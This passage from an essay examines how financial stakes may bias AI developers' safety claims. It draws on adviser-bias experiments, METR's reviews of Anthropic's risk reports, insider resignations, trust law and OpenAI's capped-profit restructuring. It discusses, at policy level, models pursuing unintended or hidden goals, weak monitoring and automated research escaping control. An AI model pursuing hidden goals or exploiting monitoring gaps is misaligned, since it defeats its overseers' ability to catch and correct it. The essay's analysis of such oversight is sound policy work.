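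Not every experiment has found that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real advisers usually believe what they say. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, adapted the coin-jar experiment to advisers who had reputations to protect, and conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is less reassuring for AI because customers can drop a developer whose chatbot gives bad answers, but would have no chance to choose again after a catastrophe.

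### From students to AI companies

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers playing for a few dollars. People who run AI companies know far more about their subject, have colleagues who can correct them, and could face lawsuits if they are careless. They may also think harder because so much depends on the answer.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the bias, though. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several companies' accounts. Although no real client was involved, auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

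Nobody can run an experiment in which people stand to gain $20 billion, so it is hard to know how much bias larger stakes add. The bias can't grow in proportion to the stake, because $2 was enough to produce a noticeable bias among the litigants and $20 billion is ten billion times as much. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI developers are biased in their own favour than of how large that bias is.

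Feedback may affect judgments about risk more than the size of the stake does. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, so an overly optimistic forecaster soon has a poor record. AI developers can learn from similar feedback about small incidents, but they get none about a global catastrophe until it happens. Before then, it is hard to tell whether a company has avoided one for five years through care or luck.

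### How much a developer's word is worth

A simple calculation shows what such a bias does to a developer's testimony. Suppose that outsiders think a new model is as likely to be safe as dangerous. The developer examines it and says that it is safe. If the model really is safe, the developer would say so 95% of the time. If it is dangerous, the developer would still call it safe 30% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is safe, now that the developer has said so:

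0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

If a stronger bias led the developer to call dangerous models safe 70% of the time, the answer would be only about 0.58. The same figures can be used to calculate the value of a warning.

| How often the developer calls a dangerous model safe | Chance the model is safe if the developer says "safe" | Chance it is dangerous if the developer says "dangerous" |
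|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 93% |
| 70% | 58% | 86% |

The more biased developer's reassurance only slightly raises the probability that its model is safe, though the model may in fact be perfectly safe. Bias is a reason to give a claim less weight, and only a very unusual kind of bias would be a reason to believe the opposite. A warning from the same developer remains strong evidence of danger, because the developer seldom calls a safe model dangerous.

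The difference also matters to people who start out fairly confident that a model is safe. If outsiders think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, the less biased developer's reassurance lowers their estimate to about 3%, and the more biased developer's lowers it to about 8%. This gap is large when the danger is a catastrophe.

Agreement among colleagues may not add much evidence. If three people with the stronger bias reached their views independently, and all three said the model was safe, even odds would rise to about 71%. But if they have read the same test results, own the same shares and talk to each other every day, they may all be making the same mistake. At the extreme, if the second and third would always repeat the first, the figure stays at 58%. Thousands of employees who think their company is careful therefore provide much less evidence than thousands of independent opinions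 would.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often real developers call a dangerous model safe. The best available substitute is to see how someone who owns no shares in the developer judges the same evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates how well companies control them, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That part covered the danger that the company's models might act on goals nobody intended. Anthropic thought the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Its argument relied on a series of judgments, including that serious hidden misalignment was "very unlikely" and that its precautions would probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment. These are informed opinions about things that are very hard to measure, so motivated reasoning could easily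 influence them.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. This matters for the safety case because a model's limited abilities protect the public whoever built it. They are therefore not evidence that Anthropic is especially careful, and they will protect people less as models improve.

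Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit these examples, since describing gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit them. But even a careful reader of the published report would have come away with too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

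In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". The worry is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI and speed it up beyond anyone's control. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

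In all three reviews, METR found Anthropic's position weaker, or closer to a danger sign, than the company's own account suggested. A self-serving bias would produce this pattern. But if errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would favor the company one time in eight, and critical reviewers usually find that an argument claims too much. The evidence of bias would be stronger if METR had reviewed many such reports and almost never found one too pessimistic.

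Anthropic also deserves some credit for inviting the criticism. It had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it, and did neither. The limitations section of its risk report lists ways its main judgments could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks. Listing these possible errors resembles the exercise that helped the litigants.

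Anthropic was less open in November, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so seeing it would have helped readers a lot. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

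Keeping such information from rivals might make the public safer, and it also benefits Anthropic's shareholders. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic weighed these two considerations, and its own staff might find it hard to say.

METR's independence is also open to question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei named METR as the sort of evaluator that AI companies should give permanent access. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. Social ties could make reviewers too gentle even if they own no shares.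 METR's criticisms are therefore more credible than its reassurances, just as a developer's warnings are more credible than its claims to be safe.

### Employees who warn and employees who leave

Some of the strongest warnings in 2026 came from people who had been paid by the companies they criticised. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher, and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that about 100 million people saw his posts. He gave up equity by leaving, and told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

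Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His reply is striking because he still worked at Anthropic. He had a reason to be reassuring, and he was not defending a decision to leave.

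Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became widely known. He wrote that the resignation had made him want to explain his own departure sooner. He was about to join METR. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to.

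Many people who stayed also had doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

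These last two complaints are different. An executive who knowingly chooses profit over safety has seen the danger and accepted it, whereas one who is out of touch may sincerely underestimate it. Motivated reasoning could explain the underestimate, but so could a difference in information, since executives spend less time with the models than employees do and more with investors and governments. A difference in wealth is a less complete explanation, because most of the worried employees also own shares.

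In response, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It pointed out that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter. The article shows that some people who know the models well have serious doubts, but not how common those doubts are.

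Resignations can distort a company's judgment of risk. Suppose a safety team has ten members. Five put the chance of a disaster at 20% and five at 2%, so the average is 11%. If three of the more worried members resign, the average falls to about 7%, although nobody has changed their mind and the danger is the same.

In October, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging researchers who care about safety to leave. They might do more good outside, as Benton hopes to do at METR, and those who stay may come to share the company's view of itself. But the companies would still be building the models, with fewer people inside to object, which is a real drawback of his advice.

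### Judging a claim by who makes it

Most of what the public hears about frontier AI is testimony. When a company says that its monitoring would probably catch a dangerous model, people who can't examine the monitoring have to rely on the company's judgment, and its interests are directly relevant to how reliable that judgment is. Defenders of the developers can object that this reasoning attacks the speaker and ignores the argument. They would be right if Anthropic published an experiment that anyone could repeat and critics dismissed it because the founders are rich, since the results would be just as good whoever obtained them.

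Developers can therefore respond to suspicion by reducing how much others have to trust them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that current safety claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. She adds that outsiders have different incentives, since they could be harmed by a loss of control over AI but have much less to gain from going faster. Publishing evidence doesn't remove bias altogether, because someone still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

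A fairer complaint is that everyone has interests. Critics of AI companies can win donations, readers and political influence by warning of danger. Rivals gain if customers think that Anthropic is reckless. Regulators may be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for disasters than for delaying useful products. Even Bengio has some stake, since LawZero could hire some of the researchers he is urging to resign.

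The same calculation applies to everyone with a stake in the judgment. If a campaign group would call a dangerous model dangerous 95% of the time, but a safe one dangerous 70% of the time, its warning raises a 50% chance of danger to only about 58%. People should discount that warning as heavily as a similarly biased company's reassurance. The opposing biases do not necessarily cancel out, because the truth need not lie halfway between two exaggerations. Developers' bias can also have more serious consequences, because an executive who misjudges the danger may release the model, while a campaigner who misjudges it may publish a misleading essay.

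The insiders' warnings are the best objection to treating money as decisive. A financial stake makes people more likely to underrate a risk, but some resist this bias. Hubinger agreed with Coxon despite owning shares, and employees with millions of dollars in stock told a reporter that their companies should stop. The litigation experiments found an average difference between groups, so many individuals may still have judged well.

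But a warning about AI can also serve the speaker's interest. The safety justification depends on AI being dangerous, because otherwise it would hardly matter who led. Amodei's warning that AI could destroy humanity could frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also supports the case for a careful leader. Self-interest would push him to believe that AI is very dangerous in general but that his own company's AI is under control. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet is more convincing, because it counts against the belief that the company's AI is under control.

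Comparing people's overall estimates of the danger from AI is a poor way to look for bias. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, was 0.38%. The experts were more worried, but they may have been right to be, or they may have gone into the field because they were already worried. The two groups differed in much more than what they stood to gain. A better comparison would give people with and without shares in a company the same evidence about its models, then ask them whether it should release the next one.

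Attachment to the work itself may also bias judgment more than money does. In his letter, Bengio says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would solve it in time. Because the bias he describes came from love of his research, giving up money would not have removed it.

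## Why the law forbids trustees to profit

Three hundred years ago, English judges faced the problem of self-serving judgment by trustees. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit and often knows far more about it than that person does, so it is hard to tell whether the trustee's own interests have influenced a decision. The judges made even honest trustees hand over whatever they gained from the position, without asking whether self-interest had influenced them.

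The no-conflict rule forbids trustees to put themselves where their own interest may conflict with their duty. The no-profit rule forbids them to make an unauthorised profit from their position. Lord Upjohn, one of the judges in *Phipps v Boardman*, treated the no-profit rule as part of the no-conflict rule. Both rules also apply to other fiduciaries, such as lawyers and company directors, who have a duty to act loyally for someone else.

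The rules against trustees profiting apply to AI developers only by analogy. The law generally allows founders and directors to own shares in their companies, and Anthropic is not a trustee for the public, so these rules give the public no claim to the founders' $20 billion stakes. But a developer that justifies its power on safety grounds claims to hold that power for other people's sake, as a trustee does, and courts have long experience with people in that position.

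### The child's lease

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a man had left the lease of a market's profits to a trustee for the benefit of a child. When the lease was about to end, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he would have no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid and could not rely on a child's promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease himself.

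In *Keech v Sandford*, the Lord Chancellor made the trustee transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits, though he also protected the trustee from the obligations that came with the lease. He did not accuse the trustee of fraud, and he admitted that it might seem hard to make the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he feared that if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, few would manage to renew a lease for a child. The rule was not meant to compensate the child for a loss, since the landlord had already refused to give the child the lease.

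### The solicitor who made money for everyone

*Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, is closer to the case of an AI developer because the beneficiaries gained too. A manufacturer had left his estate in trust for his widow and children. The estate included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Phipps v Boardman* (1965), Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the sons, represented the trust at the company's annual meeting in December 1956. They got a hostile reception and decided that someone would have to take over the company.

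The trust's terms did not allow it to buy the shares. Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, adds that it had no money for them and that a court was unlikely to give permission. Wilfred Fox, the only trustee who took much part in the trust's business, would not consider a purchase by the trust "under any circumstances". In evidence that appears in the House of Lords' *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Fox testified that he was "only too glad" when Boardman and Tom Phipps proposed to buy the shares with their own money.

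The two men eventually bought about 18,700 shares, mostly for £4.50 each. Boardman used his position as the trust's solicitor to get the shareholders' names, and while negotiating he learned a lot about the company's factories and accounts. After the takeover he sold its unprofitable parts and paid the proceeds to shareholders. According to exq.pages.dev's *Boardman v Phipps*, the trust received £47,000 and the two men made £75,000.

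Tom's brother John then sued them for five-eighteenths of their profit, which was his share of the estate. Hicks notes that John did not accuse them of dishonesty and accepted that they deserved generous pay for their work. John won in all three courts, though the House of Lords divided three to two. The main objection was that the two men had made their profit with information they got while representing the trust. Lord Upjohn dissented because he thought no reasonable person would have seen a real possibility of conflict. The trustees were never going to ask Boardman whether they should buy the shares themselves, but if they had, he would have had a reason to advise against it.

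AI founders could similarly argue that the public was not going to build careful frontier AI, so they did it at their own risk, and everyone benefited. If they owed the public what Boardman owed the trust, they could keep only generous pay for their work. Their position is weaker than Boardman's in one respect, because the trust had clearly gained from what he did, whereas people dispute whether any developer has made the public safer. But it is stronger in another, because the public never hired the founders, whereas Boardman had agreed to act for the trust and used what he learned in that role.

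### Why the rule ignores motives

An Ohio court explained in 1875 that it set aside a trustee's self-interested deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". The legal historian John Langbein quotes this in a critique of the rule, *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). A beneficiary may be unable to prove what a trustee knew or intended, and under a strict rule doesn't have to. The rule also reduces temptation, since trustees have little reason to pursue a profit they know they will have to hand over.

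The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) upheld the rule. Three executives had taken a business opportunity from the firms they worked for and made $179 million from it, according to Mondaq's *Rukhadze judgment a timely reminder of fiduciary duties and the profit rule* (2025). They argued that fiduciaries should not have to hand over a profit they could have made without breaching any duty. All seven judges ruled against them. The majority thought the rule deters disloyalty because fiduciaries inevitably have to hand over the profit, and that the executives' proposal would weaken this deterrent. The executives could keep about a quarter of the money as an allowance for their work and skill.

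One of the judges, Lord Leggatt, thought the true rule was narrower and only barred fiduciaries from using property, information or opportunities that belong to the people they serve. Most AI developers would prefer this version, because they could say their money and research never belonged to the public. OpenAI would find that harder to say, because it began as a charity. The law firm Withers' *Single-minded loyalty* points out that charity trustees usually face stricter rules than company directors.

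Samet (2008) gives a different reason for strictness, which is that fiduciaries may deceive themselves. Trustees who have convinced themselves that a profitable deal is best for the child will sincerely tell the court so. Punishing only bad faith would not deter them, because they believe they are acting in good faith. If the law takes the profit whatever their motive, they have less reason to deceive themselves. Samet's argument fits the experiments on advisers' commissions.

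### Who could consent for everyone

Fiduciaries may keep a profit if the people they serve know the important facts and consent, but Boardman did not get that consent. He and Tom Phipps told the other beneficiaries nothing at the outset. They wrote to two of the three trustees but did not consult the third, the manufacturer's widow, who was in her eighties and had dementia. The daughter, Mrs Noble, replied to Boardman's letter by asking whether the trust fund would pay for the shares, so she had not understood that he was buying them for himself. Langbein explains that even with informed consent, the terms must be fair when the trustee has a stake.

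To get consent on these terms, a frontier developer would have to ask everyone its technology could endanger, possibly all 8 billion people alive and others not yet born. Customers and shareholders can agree only for themselves. People also can't give informed consent while the developer withholds important evidence about the risk, even for good reasons. Anthropic may have had such reasons when it redacted METR's findings.

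The law has substitutes for consent when beneficiaries can't speak for themselves. A court can appoint someone to represent children and the unborn, and can approve a deal in advance if it is in their best interest. Charitable trusts have no definite beneficiaries, so in the United States the state's attorney general usually enforces them. A trustee who gets the attorney general's approval for a deal is safe in practice.

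By analogy, a legislature could set the terms on which AI developers may profit. This would give the public some say, but the US Congress does not represent people in Kenya or India, who would be just as exposed to a global catastrophe. An agreement among many governments would cover more people, though some don't answer to their citizens. Either kind of approval would still be much better than letting developers set their own terms, but a legislature that has never considered the question has not given its approval.

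### Should a good deal excuse the profit?

Langbein thinks the strict rule has outlived its purpose. He calls it "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless lawsuit. When English judges settled the rule, around 1800, the Court of Chancery relied on written answers to questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody could cross-examine a witness in court. Modern courts allow cross-examination and can demand a trustee's records, so Langbein would let a trustee with a personal stake prove that the deal was prudent and made in the beneficiaries' best interest. Without that proof, he would still presume that the trustee had acted wrongly.

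Langbein is most persuasive when he shows how the rule can hurt the people it protects. In an Illinois case, *In re Will of Gleeson*, a landowner died fifteen days before planting season without having leased out a farm for the year. The trustee, who was already the tenant, openly renewed the lease to himself because it was hard to find another good tenant in time. The trust lost nothing, but the court made him hand over his profit from the crop. Langbein says the lesson for the next trustee is to let the land go unused.

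The rule can also discourage useful risks. Suppose a venture that would help a trust has an even chance of making its backer £60,000 or losing him £40,000. On average he would gain £10,000. If he had to hand over any profit but bear any loss, he would lose £20,000 on average, so he would probably not back the venture. An allowance for his work would reduce this problem but might not solve it.

Company law once had the same strict rule but abandoned it. A director who wants to do business with the company must now disclose the conflict and let directors without a stake decide whether the deal is fair. Some American law on agents has also moved toward Langbein's position. JD Supra's *Sole interest or best interest* quotes a model statute under which an agent who acts carefully in a client's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. It criticizes such reforms because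 they "water down the fiduciary principle". Melanie Leslie defended the strict rule against Langbein in the William & Mary Law Review (2005).

Langbein concedes some differences between trusts and companies that favour his critics. Shareholders can sell their shares, while beneficiaries usually can't leave a trust. A company normally has several directors who can check one another, while a trust often has a single trustee. Samet's point about self-deception is also a problem for Langbein, because cross-examination is better at exposing liars than people who believe what they say. His partial answer is that the court would ask what a prudent trustee would have thought, so sincerity would not excuse an imprudent deal. But this test works best when outsiders can judge the deal, as when land or a painting has a market price.

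In AI, the equivalent of the unused farmland is a careful developer that might never exist if nobody could profit from it. Anyone who accepts the incentive argument should take that loss seriously. But the public is more like the beneficiaries of a trust than like shareholders, because it can't opt out of a catastrophe, and nobody can establish afterwards what a rival would have done in the developer's place. Even under Langbein's rule, the developer would bear the burden of proof.

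### A legitimate interest that must not dominate

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson took a more tolerant view of gain in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article about doctors and medical researchers. He distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's health, from secondary interests, such as income or prestige. A secondary interest is usually legitimate and may even be necessary, since doctors have to earn a living. The danger is that income will dominate a surgeon's judgment about whether to operate, or that patients will reasonably fear that it does.

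Thompson thought rules should concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and control than other secondary interests, not because it is always the most harmful. He also thought a conflict is worse when the gain is larger, the professional has more discretion, more people could suffer, and fewer people can hold the professional to account. Frontier developers have serious conflicts by all four measures, so there is much more reason to guard against their leaders' desire for money than against a surgeon's, even if it is just as legitimate.

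### What each remedy can fix

Trust law, company law and Thompson's account suggest five remedies: forbid the gain, limit it, make people hand it over, move the decision to someone without a stake, or disclose the stake.

Forbidding the leaders of AI developers to own shares would remove their main financial reason to take risks with safety, but not their wish for control or admiration. Some capable people might refuse the job, and investors might object because they want managers to share their losses.

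A limit on a founder's gains keeps some of the incentive but works unevenly. Under a $100 million limit, a founder who has already made that much gets nothing more from a risky release, but one who has made $60 million can still profit from it. A founder at the limit may also take risks to avoid falling below it.

Handing over the gain works best when it is certain, as the Supreme Court's majority stressed, so a promise that a founder can break is a weaker safeguard than a legal duty. The recipient also matters, because a founder whose money goes to a favourite charity still wants a high share price, and the charity then wants one too. Handing over the profit also cannot undo a catastrophe.

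Founders could keep their money and let other people make the choices it might distort. But those people need independent information as well as independent finances. The trustees in *Boardman* could have objected to the takeover, but one of them, Mrs Noble, relied completely on the advice of the man making it. A board that owns no shares but learns everything about the company from its executives would be in much the same position.

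Disclosure is the easiest remedy but does the least by itself. People tend not to adjust enough for a conflict of interest they know about, as in the coin-jar experiment, and knowing about a founder's stake doesn't help people who can't avoid the risk. But the other remedies depend on disclosure, because outsiders can't enforce a limit or check that a decision-maker has no stake without knowing who owns what.

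## Capped profits at OpenAI

From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI combined two of these remedies by capping what its investors and staff could earn and promising everything above the cap to a charity. No other frontier developer had done as much to separate its owners' wealth from the success of its technology. OpenAI removed the cap once investors began to have a real chance of reaching it.

### How the cap worked

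By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that building AGI would take billions of dollars for computers and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it described as "a hybrid of a for-profit and nonprofit". The arrangement had four parts:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that its mission came first, even at the expense of their own stakes.
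2. Investors put in money, and employees received stakes much like shares in a start-up.
3. Each of them could receive profits only up to a maximum agreed in advance. For the first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, this was 100 times their investment.
4. Any profit above these limits belonged to the nonprofit.

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained at the time. If the investor's share of the profits would have been $3 billion without the cap, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

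A cap of 100 times may hardly seem like a limit. Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of a company then worth $1 billion. Even if later investors didn't dilute that stake, it would reach the $1 billion cap only when the company was worth $100 billion. Very few start-ups grow a hundredfold, so in nearly every outcome the investor would do just as well under the cap as with ordinary shares.

OpenAI meant the cap for the unlikely case in which one company built AGI and took a large part of the world's income. It capped returns at a multiple of the investment, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI might then "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", roughly everything that people could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it.

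The cap was a good answer to the main weakness of the incentive argument. If a careful developer needs large returns to attract capital, it needs only enough to satisfy investors, and the public could have the rest. OpenAI also tried to keep self-interest out of financial decisions by letting only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But in the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it might update its "implementation as the world changes".

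### The cap after 2019

The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as the risk to investors fell. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's July 2019 investment. When Microsoft invested much more in January 2023, it was to receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns up to a predetermined limit, according to Fortune (2023).

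An online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what outsiders later learned. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

A limit that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years and is more than 15 times as high after 15. Investors who had not yet reached the limit would never reach it unless their stakes grew faster than 20% a year. If the reports were right, OpenAI had already weakened its promise considerably without telling the public, so people had little chance to object.

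### From the 2024 funding round to the May 2025 plan

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive, which reminded investors that the board could overrule them. The following year, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion on condition that it free itself from the nonprofit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*. By 2025 they could have reclaimed $26.6 billion if OpenAI had not restructured to their satisfaction.

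OpenAI first planned to have a new for-profit company buy the business from the nonprofit and pay with its own shares. Astral Codex Ten explains why both sides might gain. Suppose the business is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and would be worth $100 billion without it. If the nonprofit accepts 40% of the new company, it gets $40 billion for something worth $30 billion, and the other shareholders get $60 billion. But if investors would pay more because the company no longer had to put humanity before profit, part of the $70 billion increase would come from weakening the nonprofit's mission.

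Altman had suggested a price of $40 billion, and Musk's later offer of $97.4 billion made it harder for the nonprofit's directors to argue that this was fair. Meta wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI should not be allowed to turn charitable assets into private gains, and 25 charities urged him to act. Meta competes with OpenAI, so its objection deserves some of the same caution as Musk's, but the charities had less to gain.

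Some critics thought no price would be fair, because it would be hard to show that the nonprofit could serve its mission better by spending $40 billion on health and education than by controlling a leading AI developer.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI would still remove the profit caps, and everyone would hold ordinary shares. Many news reports treated the announcement as a victory for OpenAI's critics, but some critics disagreed. Page Hedley, a former employee, helped organise the open letters *Not for Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring.

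### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, acts for its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", but only voters in Delaware, a state with about a million people, elect the attorney general.

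Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. On 28 October 2025 she announced that she would not object to the restructuring. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, had reached a written agreement with OpenAI the day before. The main conditions in the agreement, published by the California Attorney General (2025), are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
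- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
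- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up control of the company or change the company's mission.

The rule about safety decisions is close to a legal version of Kolodny's Duty to Exclude. A director who approved a risky release to raise the share price would break the rule, even if the release turned out well. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because the director could say the release served the mission.

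Critics disagreed about how much these conditions mattered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Hedley welcomed the safety provisions but pointed out that the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. The nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to its mission, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

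None of the conditions limited anyone's profits. Bonta's agreement relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and whether it was fair depends on how much the caps had been worth.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost

OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a reorganisation of the company's ownership, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, as holding 26% of the shares. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% went to other investors and current and former employees. The value of these shares is not capped.

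To compare the two systems, let V be the total value the company eventually produces for its owners, and K the most that everyone with a capped claim could receive. If the capped claims come first, the nonprofit gets:

With caps: V − K, or nothing if V is less than K.

With shares: 0.26 × V.

The two amounts are equal when V = K / 0.74. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that K is $1 trillion.

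| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and better with caps if it is worth more. The switch from caps to shares therefore leaves it with less money if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

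The nonprofit could have lost value by trading its old claim for 26% of the company, even though OpenAI was worth only $500 billion at the time. Suppose OpenAI had a one in ten chance of being worth $5 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Its average value would be $500 billion, so the nonprofit's 26% would be worth $130 billion on average. The old claim would be worth $400 billion on average, because the nonprofit would get $4 trillion if the company succeeded.

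Whether the nonprofit is better off with the caps also depends heavily on the total of the capped claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the financial columnist Matt Levine. With that total, the nonprofit would do better with caps if OpenAI were worth more than about $368 billion, which it already was. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it, but still puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion.

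Employees had capped claims too, though it is unclear how these worked. If those claims added $300 billion to the $1 trillion in the table, the company would have to be worth more than about $1.76 trillion before the nonprofit did better with caps than under the new deal. The more others could claim before the nonprofit, the better the new deal looks for it.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. The warrant pays more the further the price rises, but OpenAI has not published the formula. Obsolete cites a report that it could bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were worth $5 trillion. Even an extra $500 billion would raise the Foundation's total at that valuation to only $1.8 trillion, compared with the $4 trillion shown in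 the table under the caps.

The reported annual rise in the caps could make a bigger difference than the warrant. If it applied to every capped claim, $1 trillion of claims in 2025 would grow to about $15 trillion by 2040. By then the nonprofit would do better under the caps than under the new deal only if the company were worth more than about $21 trillion. Critics who compare the new deal with the caps of 2019 may overstate what the nonprofit lost in 2025, because OpenAI may have already given much of it away by letting the caps rise.

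### OpenAI's reasons for ending the caps

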